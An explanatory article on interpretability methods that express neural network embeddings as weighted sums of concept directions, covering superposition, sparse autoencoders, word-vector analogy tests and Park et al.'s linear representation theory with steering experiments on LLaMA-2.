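# Explaining neural network representations as linear combinations of concepts

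## What it means to write an embedding as a sum of concepts

A neural network turns its input, such as a word, a sentence or a picture, into lists of numbers and computes with them. Interpretability research tries to find out what these numbers represent. Many of its methods write one of these lists as a weighted sum of other lists, each of which represents a concept that a person can name. For example, the list for "queen" might be the sum of "royalty" with a large weight, "woman" with a smaller weight, and a remainder without a name. If such a sum is right, a few words replace several thousand unlabelled numbers. Showing that it is right takes more work than finding it, because many different sums can produce the same list.

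### Vectors inside a network

A vector is a list of numbers. One can draw a vector with two entries, such as (3, 4), as an arrow from the origin of a graph to the point three across and four up. Multiplying a vector by a number stretches the arrow, and adding two vectors, entry by entry, places the start of one arrow at the tip of the other. A linear combination, or weighted sum, does both, as in 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3).

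The inner product of two vectors is the number found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For example, the inner product of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866) is 0.5. For vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The arithmetic is the same for vectors with thousands of entries.

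An embedding is a vector that a model uses to represent a word, a text or an image. A language model looks up an embedding for each piece of text it receives, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. The word "bank" has the same looked-up embedding in every sentence, but its activations differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The model also stores a vector for each possible output word, called the word's unembedding. It scores each word that might come next by taking the inner product of the word's unembedding with the final activation. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

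### The general equation

The methods all fill in some version of the same equation:

h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + e

The vector h is the embedding or activation to be explained. Each d is a concept direction, a vector that researchers take to stand for one concept, and the m directions together form the dictionary. Each z is a coefficient, the weight of one direction for this particular h. The offset b is a baseline that is the same for every input, though some methods leave it out. The reconstruction error e is whatever the weighted sum fails to reproduce.

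Doubling a direction's length and halving its coefficient leaves the sum unchanged, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out. Researchers therefore often fix the length of every direction at 1. Without such a convention, a coefficient of 3 in one dictionary may not represent the same amount as a coefficient of 3 in another.

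Two figures usually accompany a decomposition. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the vectors that the sums reproduce, and it equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction. L0 is the number of non-zero coefficients, and a decomposition with a low L0 is sparse. A decomposition can have good values of both without explaining anything about the network. For example, a dictionary of unlimited size could hold one direction for every input in the data, so that every reconstruction would be perfect with a single coefficient. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) discusses this limiting case.

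The methods differ most in where the dictionary comes from. Conceptor (Chefer et al., 2023) takes its directions from a text-to-image model's existing word vectors. Park et al. (2023) use the differences between counterfactual pairs, pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" that differ in only one concept. Cunningham et al. (2023) learn the directions from data with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions.

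### One vector, two exact decompositions

Take a flat plane and three directions of length 1, set 60 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, 0.866)

Let the vector to explain be h = (0.5, 0.866), with no offset. One exact decomposition is d₂ with coefficient 1. Another is d₁ + d₃, since (1 − 0.5, 0 + 0.866) = h. Both have zero error, so no measure of reconstruction can distinguish them. Mixtures also work, such as half of each of the three directions. The solution is not unique because the two entries of h give two equations for three unknown coefficients. Every overcomplete dictionary, meaning one with more directions than the space has dimensions, has this problem.

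The inner products of h with the three directions are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Using these as coefficients would give a vector 1.5 times as long as h, so they can't serve as its coefficients. Inner products and coefficients are the same only when the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other.

So the method needs an extra rule, which is usually to choose the sparsest of the decompositions that fit equally well, meaning the one with the lowest L0. This rule selects d₂, which has an L0 of 1, over d₁ + d₃, which has an L0 of 2. Many methods instead minimise the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which is easier, and here they also select d₂. But the sparsest decomposition can contain the wrong concepts. If d₁ stands for "red", d₃ for "triangle" and d₂ for "velvet", a picture of a red triangle would be decomposed as "velvet" with no reconstruction error.

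Preferring a sparse sum in effect assumes that concepts seldom occur together. If red, triangle and velvet each appear independently in one input out of a hundred, then velvet alone is 99 times as common as a red triangle without velvet, and the rule will seldom be wrong about this vector. In a collection of photographs full of triangular road signs, red triangles without velvet could easily be more common than velvet alone.

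When the dictionary is learned from data, the same preference affects which directions it contains. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes how a single "red triangle" direction can match the reconstruction of "red" plus "triangle" at a lower L0, so training for sparsity discourages learning the two separately. Smith gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six directions suffice, but a sparse autoencoder with spare capacity may learn all nine combinations. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal sparse dictionary must satisfy, whatever the data. Under those conditions, two concepts with closely aligned directions are unstable if they are never both absent, and tend to merge. A strange-looking direction may therefore result from the training objective without reflecting anything about the network.

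### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The equation is of interest only if networks store concepts as directions, a claim known as the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, divide the hypothesis into two parts: the inner product of an activation with a concept's direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation shifts the model's behaviour accordingly.

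Smith separated two readings of the claim that researchers had often conflated. In the strong form, all the features (the field's word for concepts as the network represents them) that a network uses are directions. In the weak form, some are. If the strong form holds, a good enough dictionary should shrink the error e to almost nothing. If only the weak form holds, e may contain structure that no set of single directions captures. Smith thought the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and added that neither implies that people can understand the directions. For example, a network might use one direction to keep a running count, like the counter in a programming loop, that corresponds to nothing in its input or output.

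The evidence since then has gone against the strong form. For example, some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Barez and colleagues now call the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weak form is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some" the claim covers. The survey proposes that a claim should name the model, the layer, the concept and the data.

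Their survey includes a case in which the result depended on which concept was tested. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on records of Othello games, using linear probes, which are linear functions fitted to predict a property from an activation. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. Someone who tested only for colour would have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

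If concepts are directions, a space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand of them at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Most later work uses the formulation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which relies on the fact that the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

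The drawback is interference between concepts. If only "triangle" is present in the plane above, then h = d₃. Its inner product with the "red" direction d₁ should be 0, because red is absent, but it is −0.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits any such inner product into the signal, the cross-talk from other concepts and a residual.

They also work through the smallest case, with two concepts in one dimension. The activation is a single number, +1 if only the first concept is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither or both are. A decoder that goes by the sign errs only when both are present. If each concept occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, the decoder misreads two concepts per 10,000 inputs on average. Reserving the dimension for one concept and ignoring the other would cause a hundred misreadings over the same inputs.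 Sharing the dimension causes fewer errors because the concepts rarely occur together. When several concepts are present at once, information can be lost permanently. If three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart and all are present with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero. An input with none of the concepts also has an activation of zero, so no decoder can distinguish the two.

Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements by itself. They trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions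 pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

How far this carries over to large language models remains open. Single neurons, the individual entries of an activation, often respond to several unrelated concepts. This is commonly used to argue for superposition, but it does not prove it. It has to happen when there are more features than neurons, because not every feature can have its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours stored in two dimensions. But it can also happen without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two concepts at right angles, one per neuron, and rotate them by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, although the concepts are still at right angles. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary learning can find interpretable directions even without superposition, so its successes do not prove the hypothesis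 either.

### Four claims that need different evidence

A researcher who presents a decomposition may be claiming recoverability, semantic interpretability, mechanistic faithfulness or behavioural utility. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish these four claims in their review of 138 studies of sparse autoencoders.

Recoverability means that the method finds the structure that is really there, which in the example above is "red" and "triangle", not "velvet". Testing this directly requires knowing the true concepts beforehand. That is possible with artificial data, where the researcher plants the directions, but no list of true concepts exists for a real language model. As the example shows, a good reconstruction is not evidence enough, because a method can reconstruct an embedding well from the wrong concepts. A more modest check is whether repeated runs agree. According to *Toward Identifiable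 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same autoencoder trained twice on the same data may yield different concepts, and a method whose results change from run to run cannot reliably recover any true structure. Agreement does not prove recovery either, since two runs can agree on a wrong concept such as "velvet".

Semantic interpretability is about whether a direction's label is accurate. Labeling a direction "red triangle" means predicting which inputs will give it a large coefficient. That prediction should be tested on examples not used to choose the label, including near misses such as red squares. A direction can pass this test even if the network builds red triangles from two separate parts, so an accurate label does not establish recoverability.

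A decomposition is mechanistically faithful if the model uses its parts in computation. An activation can contain information that no later layer uses, so Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. A probe gives evidence about formation. Testing use requires changing a coefficient, running the rest of the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that even a successful edit shows what the manipulation does, and that more evidence is needed to explain how the model computes without it.

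Behavioural utility is success at a stated task, so what counts as useful depends on the task. LangSAE, a system reviewed by Lamsiyah and colleagues, removes information about a text's language from its embedding so that a search engine can match documents by meaning across languages. CLaS-Bench tests steering, which means adding a direction to an activation to change the output. There the aim is to strengthen the same kind of information until the model answers in a chosen language. Both uses can succeed without establishing how the model itself handles language. A direction for sentiment may predict whether a film review is favourable, and may even make a model write more cheerfully, even if the model uses something else to judge the review.

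## Early tests on word vectors

The idea that directions carry meaning became popular in 2013 through work on word vectors, which are much simpler than the activations of a modern language model. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) presented two methods, together known as word2vec, for learning one fixed vector per word from a large body of text. In the more successful method, skip-gram, a small model takes a word and predicts the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts require similar predictions, so training gives them similar vectors.

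The differences between vectors also seemed to carry meaning. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word other than those three is "queen". This would be expected if word vectors were sums of concept directions, because subtracting "man" from "woman" would cancel what the two words share and leave a gender direction. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) trace one of their three senses of "linear representation" to this idea, and their counterfactual pairs also come from it.

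### The analogy test

Mikolov and two co-authors had already shown the effect in vectors from a recurrent network. The word2vec paper introduced a large test of it, now known as the Google set, with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. Each has the form "a is to a\* as b is to what?", for example "man is to woman as king is to what?" The method computes b + a\* − a and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Only the expected word is correct, so a synonym counts as a mistake.

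The best skip-gram model, which had 1,000 dimensions and was trained on six billion words, answered 65.6 per cent of the analogy questions correctly. Guessing from a vocabulary of a million words would score almost zero. Mikolov and colleagues also published some of the errors, such as one model giving "tapas" as the French counterpart of Japan's sushi. A year later GloVe, which fits vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other, reached 75 per cent on the same questions.

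Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built a harder test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. The GloVe vectors they trained scored 80.4 per cent on the Google set but only 28.5 per cent on BATS. Park and colleagues later took word pairs from BATS.

The drop comes from the choice of relations, not from stricter marking, since BATS accepts several answers where several are right. In the Google set, 57 per cent of the questions about meaning come from two categories that both cover countries and their capitals. BATS covers 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, split equally among four types: inflection (student, students), word formation (able, unable), dictionary relations such as synonymy, and world knowledge such as capitals or the sounds animals make. With a similar GloVe model, Drozd, Gladkova and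 Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, got 60 per cent on inflection and 32 per cent on world knowledge, but only 11 per cent on dictionary relations and 10 per cent on word formation.

### The barred answers

A second weakness of the high scores was that the search for the nearest vector excluded the question's own words, a rule Mikolov and colleagues mention only in a parenthesis. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, trained new word2vec vectors and removed this rule. The nearest word was then b in 93 per cent of cases and a\* in another 5 per cent, so king − man + woman typically gives "king".

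When "king" is excluded as an answer, a word close to it can be chosen regardless of what the offset (the difference a\* − a) contributes. Linzen measured this effect by testing methods that ignore or reverse the offset. Answering with the nearest neighbour of b scored 70 per cent on plurals, and moving in the opposite direction, b − (a\* − a), scored 45 per cent. Over all categories, the standard offset method averaged 60 per cent, 36 points more than the nearest neighbour, so the offset did contribute something.

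Linzen also reversed the questions. If the offset alone determined the answers, accuracy should be the same in both directions. Instead, it fell from 90 to 53 per cent on one set of capitals and countries, and from 69 to 17 per cent on American cities and their states. The second drop is partly because many cities share a state, so their offsets can't all be equal.

Some algebra in Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, makes the shortcut visible. For vectors of length 1, the method ranks each candidate word x by

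cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a\*)

because the inner product distributes over the sum, and the length of b − a + a\* is the same for every candidate. One large term can decide the ranking. Asked "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the method answered "Mosul". Iraq is slightly more similar to England than Mosul is (0.153 against 0.130), but Mosul is much more similar to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631).

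Levy and Goldberg then scored direction alone, choosing the x for which x − b is most nearly parallel to a\* − a. Accuracy on the Google set fell from 63 to 15 per cent. They suggest that for "king" this rule finds a word for something female but not necessarily royal. On another test, where the candidates were a short list of word pairs already known to be related, the direction-only rule scored 45 per cent and the original rule 38 per cent.

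How parallel would the offsets have to be for the test to work without the bar? Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, derive the condition. For vectors of length 1, "queen" beats "king" only if

(woman − man) · (queen − king) > 1 − cos(king, queen)

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of queen − king. If the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must therefore exceed 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. Fournier and colleagues found that in the word2vec vectors they examined, the average cosine between offsets of the same relation was 0.295 for inflections and lower for the other types of relation.

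### What survives of the claim

A cosine of 0.295 is too small for the arithmetic to work, but it is well above the average of 0.000 for randomly chosen word pairs. However, offsets can line up even when the vectors don't encode which capital belongs to which country. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing.

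Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairs within each relation and asked whether the true offsets were more parallel than the shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that a cosine between two true offsets exceeds a cosine between two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means no difference. For word2vec on BATS they found:

| Type of relation | Usual test | Question words allowed | Mean cosine of offsets | Pairing consistency |
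|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.539 |

For inflection, the original claim holds in a weaker form, since the pairs share a common direction but individual pairs deviate far from it. For world knowledge, most of the parallelism doesn't depend on matching the words correctly, since shuffled pairs still had a mean cosine of 0.170. Excluding the question words as possible answers slightly lowered the score in that row, and doing so can rule out the right answer. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) gives the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the answer, "white", is already in the question.

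Rogers and colleagues also show that the offset from a single word pair can be unreliable. They added the offsets of ten verb pairs, such as "tell" and "retell", to the vector for "marry". Only the offset from "apply" to "reapply" led to "remarry"; others led to "marrying", "eloped" or "fiancée". One remedy is to use many pairs at once. Drozd and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of the target class, such as words for women, and looked for a word that the classifier accepts and that is also close to "king". With skip-gram vectors, this raised accuracy on word formation from 11 to 46 per cent. The classifier was a logistic regression, which is a linear probe, so the vectors contained linear information that a single offset did not capture. This information is about which class a word belongs to, so the method has less information to use when the target words form no coherent class,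 as with synonyms.

The structure was already in the statistics of the text, and neural network training preserved it. Levy and Goldberg built vectors directly from co-occurrence counts, with one entry for each possible neighbouring word. With an improved scoring rule, accuracy on the Google questions was 68 per cent for these vectors, against 67 per cent for word2vec. A 2025 review, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, lists much the same problems with analogy tests but reports that they remain a popular benchmark.

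### Word senses as a weighted sum

The word "tie" can mean a garment or a drawn match, but word2vec and GloVe give it a single vector. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argue that the vector for a word with several senses is close to an average of the vectors those senses would have had as separate words, weighted by how often each sense occurs.

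They derive this from a simple model of how text arises. The model draws a topic vector c from a Gaussian distribution, then draws each word w in a short window independently, with probability proportional to exp(c · v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. Words that point the same way as the topic are the likeliest. One can now estimate the topic from a single word or from the whole window, and the two estimates must agree on average. Setting them equal gives

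v_w ≈ A u_w

Here u_w is the average of the word vectors in all windows that contain w, and A is a linear transformation that is the same for every word. The rest is bookkeeping. Suppose "tie" occurs 400 times, 300 times as a garment and 100 times as a match. Then u_tie is three quarters of the garment average plus one quarter of the match average, and a linear transformation preserves weighted sums:

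v_tie ≈ 0.75 v_garment + 0.25 v_match

The model ignores grammar and word order, so the result needed testing on real text. Arora and colleagues first fitted the transformation A on two thirds of the vocabulary and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining third. The average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was about 0.95, compared with 0.58 without the transformation.

Arora and colleagues tested the weighted sum by making ambiguous words artificially. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word with a new merged word, and trained a GloVe vector for it. The original words' vectors served as the true sense vectors. The average cosine between the merged word's vector and the predicted sum was 0.91 with ten merged pairs, and 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 per cent of the vocabulary. This is strong evidence that the vector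 points in the predicted direction, but weaker evidence that it equals the sum, because even with ten pairs the squared error was 29 per cent of the predicted vector's squared length. Random pairs are also unrelated in meaning, whereas the senses of a real word often overlap. For real words, they built sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The average cosine between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was between 0.72 and 0.76, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector in 300 dimensions and three senses.

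Both of these tests start from known senses. Finding unknown senses is harder, because the vector for "tie", taken alone, can be decomposed in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding, which searches for a dictionary of directions and the words' coefficients together to minimise the total squared error over all words. They allowed about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space and at most five non-zero coefficients per word. All words share these directions, so a clothing direction can reduce the error for "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". Sparse autoencoders later applied the same principle to activations.

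The words nearest to the five directions for "tie" were "trousers" and "blouse"; "season" and "teams"; "scoreline" and "goalless"; "wires" and "cables"; and "operatic" and "soprano". The last direction is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues report that the final one or two often are. Around 100 of the 2,000 directions in the dictionary had no discernible meaning. But runs from different random starting points produced largely the same dictionary.

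A "police lineup" test compared the method with people. It used 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses, each described by eight related words; for one sense of "bat", these included "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave". The method, or a person, had to pick a word's true senses out of 20 candidates. When the method chose four, 65 per cent of its choices were right and it found 75 per cent of the true senses. Random choices would be right about 18 per cent of the time. The method's performance was similar to that of graduate students who were non-native speakers and had used English for seven to ten years. The directions account for only part of this result. Two thousand of them are too few to cover the senses in a dictionary, so the scoring also used the similarity between each candidate and the word's whole vector.

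### Dependence on model, relation and data

The lineup result also depended on the vectors. Precision fell by only about 2 points with GloVe, but by 25 with vectors from another factorisation of co-occurrence counts. In analogy tests, the ranking of models could change with the method. Drozd and colleagues compared GloVe with compressed count vectors on the Google set. GloVe led by 80 per cent to 58 with offsets, but the count vectors were slightly ahead, by 75 to 74, with the classifier.

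Scores depended just as much on the relation tested. Fournier and colleagues found that the input embeddings of GPT-2, an early large language model, scored 12 per cent on inflection, compared with 69 for word2vec, but 36 per cent on word formation, compared with 16 for word2vec. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe's lower score on BATS than on the Google set as a sign that linear structure depends on the model, the data set and the feature tested. An average over many relations hides this variation, and a single example such as "king" and "queen" cannot show it.

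## What Park et al. prove about linear representations

The analogy tests checked only whether the differences between word vectors are parallel. Park and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a language model can represent a concept linearly. In the subspace sense, "woman" minus "man", "queen" minus "king" and all similar differences point in the same direction. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can predict the concept from an activation. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to an activation changes this concept in the output without changing others. Park and colleagues prove that the three senses agree under certain conditions, so pairs of words are enough to build both a probe and a steering vector. They test this on LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters.

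### The softmax model and counterfactual pairs

The proofs concern only the last step of a language model, from the final activation to the probabilities of the next word. Write λ(x) for the final activation on a text x, here called the context vector, and γ(y) for the unembedding of a word y. Then

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. It is the same for every y, so it cancels when one compares two words:

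log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The left-hand side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king", which is 0 when the two are equally likely and positive when "queen" is more likely. Most of what follows comes from this equation.

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that the context influences, that influences the next word, and that can change on its own. They consider only concepts with two values, such as male and female, and assume that the value can be determined from the word, as it can for each member of a counterfactual pair. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because no word can make both changes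 at once.

### From word pairs to probes and steering vectors

Suppose that for every gender pair, the difference between the two unembeddings is a positive multiple of one vector, γ_gender. Substituting this into the equation for the log-odds gives the measurement theorem. If the next word is one of the two members of a pair, the log-odds of the female one are

α λ(x) · γ_gender

where the positive number α depends on the pair. The same direction therefore works as a linear probe for "king" and "queen" and for "roi" and "reine", though perhaps with different strengths. It also has an advantage over a probe fitted to data. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French could pick up gender as well, whereas a direction built from word pairs could not.

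For steering, Park and colleagues start from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second context makes female words likelier but leaves the odds of every separable concept as they were. If the differences between all such context vectors are positive multiples of one vector, λ_gender, then

λ_gender · γ_gender > 0 and λ_gender · γ_language = 0

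The intervention theorem describes the effect of adding c times λ_gender to any context vector λ. The log-odds of "roi" against "king" become α(λ + cλ_gender) · γ_language. The added term, αcλ_gender · γ_language, is zero, so these log-odds stay the same, while the log-odds of "queen" against "king" rise in proportion to c.

So each concept has two directions, one in the unembedding space and one in the context vector space. Both have the same number of entries, so it is tempting to use one in place of the other.

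### Why training does not fix the angles

Suppose a two-dimensional model has γ_gender = (1, 0) and γ_language = (0, 1). Multiplying every unembedding by the matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which turns (a, b) into (a + b, b), changes the two directions to (1, 0) and (1, 1). The cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.71.

To compensate, multiply every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, which turns (a, b) into (a, b − a). The context vector (2, 3), for example, becomes (2, 1). Its inner products with the two directions were 2 and 3 before the change, and they are 2 and 3 after it. The same holds for every context and word, because

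(A⁻ᵀλ) · (Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ · γ

All the model's predictions stay the same. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the predictions, so it has the same value for both versions. Using any other invertible matrix in place of A, or adding a constant vector to all the unembeddings, also leaves the predictions unchanged. An ordinary cosine between two concept directions may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

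The example also shows that confusing the two kinds of direction can make steering affect an unintended concept. After the change, the steering direction for gender is (1, −1), which has inner product 1 with γ_gender and 0 with γ_language. Steering with γ_gender itself, (1, 0), would raise the log-odds of French words as much as those of female words.

### The causal inner product

Park et al. fix this by choosing a different inner product, uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. They call it a causal inner product if it makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Mγ_gender is then the steering direction λ_gender, up to its length, because its ordinary inner product is positive with γ_gender and zero with the direction of every separable concept. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, only one direction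 meets these conditions.

It remains to find M. Let G be a matrix whose columns are the directions of d mutually separable concepts, where d is the number of dimensions, each scaled to length 1 under M. Since they are perpendicular under M,

GᵀMG = I, and therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. This is no help in practice, because nobody knows G. A further assumption connects M to something measurable. Draw a word at random from the vocabulary, with equal chances for all words. Learning that it is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park and colleagues therefore assume that the word's inner products with the steering directions of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. The steering directions are the columns of MG, so in terms of the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, Cov(γ), this means

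GᵀM Cov(γ) MG = D⁻¹

for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. Substituting M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹ gives

Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ

If D is the identity matrix, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which equals M⁻¹, so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. We can compute this matrix from the unembeddings without knowing any concept directions.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the two entries of the unembeddings were originally uncorrelated, each with variance 1. After multiplication by A, their covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and its inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. Multiplying the inverse by γ_gender = (1, 0) gives (1, −1), the steering direction found above. Because the covariance matrix changes along with the unembeddings, the causal inner product of two directions is the same in every version of the model.

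The derivation needs strong assumptions. The pairs have to be exactly parallel, and LLaMA-2-7B would need 4,096 mutually separable concepts, one per dimension. The lack of correlation is plausible for words drawn from a vocabulary list, but Park and colleagues note that it may well fail for words drawn from running text. They also have no principle for choosing D. Setting it to the identity is convenient, but the choice affects the angles between concepts that are not separable. In the example before the change of coordinates, the cosine between γ_gender and the mixed direction (1, 1) is 0.71 if D is the identity, but 0.45 if its diagonal entries are 4 and 1. Gender and language are perpendicular either way.

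### Tests on LLaMA-2

The experiments cover 27 concepts, most of them from the analogy set BATS, with 4 to 63 word pairs each. They use only words that the model treats as a single token, or unit of text. "Princess", for example, is excluded because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess". The remaining tokens are noisy because some also begin other words. For example, the French word "bas" is also the beginning of "basil" and "basalt".

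For each concept, Park and colleagues averaged the differences between the paired unembeddings. They projected each pair's difference onto the average of the others, so that no pair was tested against a direction it had helped to define. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs aligned with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". Random pairs are a weaker control than the shuffled pairs that Fournier and colleagues used on word vectors, so the result for countries and capitals does not show that the model matches Paris with France in particular.

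Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, except related ones, such as the verb forms or the language pairs. The ordinary inner product also worked surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, but under it the direction from frequent to rare words overlapped with many separable concepts. On Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the ordinary inner product failed to reflect the concepts' meanings, while the causal inner product still worked.

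Park et al. tested measurement on random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The direction built from French and Spanish word pairs separated the context vectors of the French passages from those of the Spanish passages, and the gender direction did not. This is better evidence than the alignment of word pairs, because the researchers did not use the passages to define the direction.

To test intervention, Park et al. multiplied γ_gender by Cov(γ)⁻¹ and added increasing amounts of the result to the context vectors of 15 phrases that the model would complete with "king". For "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and to "queen" from 0.2 onwards. At 0.4, "king" was no longer among the top five. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word at 0.4 was "woman", followed by "queen". Across the phrases, the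 log-odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while those of "King" against "king" hardly changed.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because adding a vector v to the context vector changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by the same amount, v · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), for every phrase. The experiment therefore shows that the unembeddings of "queen" and "king" are arranged as the theory requires. It gives no evidence about how the model's earlier layers compute the context vector.

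### Categories and hierarchies

The concept "animal" has no counterfactual pairs, because no word differs in meaning from "dog" only by not referring to an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to such categories and define each one by a set of words. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) objects that a list of birds, for example, leaves out the attributes that make something a bird, such as having feathers.

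The extension adds the requirement that steering towards "animal" must not change the relative odds of words within the category. If "cat" had a larger inner product with the animal direction than "dog", steering towards animals would also favour cats over dogs. So all animal words must have the same inner product with the animal direction, and all other words must share a lower value, which is 0 with a suitable choice of origin. The gap between the two values gives the direction a natural length. With lengths fixed, one can add and subtract concepts. For example, the vector for "bird" minus the vector for "mammal" is the direction from mammals to birds.

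Steering towards "animal" should not favour birds over mammals either, so this difference has to be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". The vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" must be perpendicular to it too. A simple case in three dimensions is

animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0), bird = (1, 0, 1)

Here the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a separate part for what distinguishes mammals. The cosine between "mammal" and "bird" is 0.5 because they share the animal part. Park and colleagues therefore suggest that a dictionary with separate entries for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" may be hard to learn, and that one with entries for "animal" and each distinguishing part would be cleaner. They represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, by the polytope whose corners are their vectors, in this case a triangle.

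Park et al. tested the theory on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For Gemma, 593 noun and 364 verb categories had enough words to test. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words, then projected the unembeddings of the remaining words onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the average for held-out members also fell to about 0.

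Steering from plants towards animals raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, which is a factor of 3.4 in the odds. Steering therefore left the balance between reptiles and mammals almost unchanged on average, but not reliably for individual words.

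### Why training might produce linear structure

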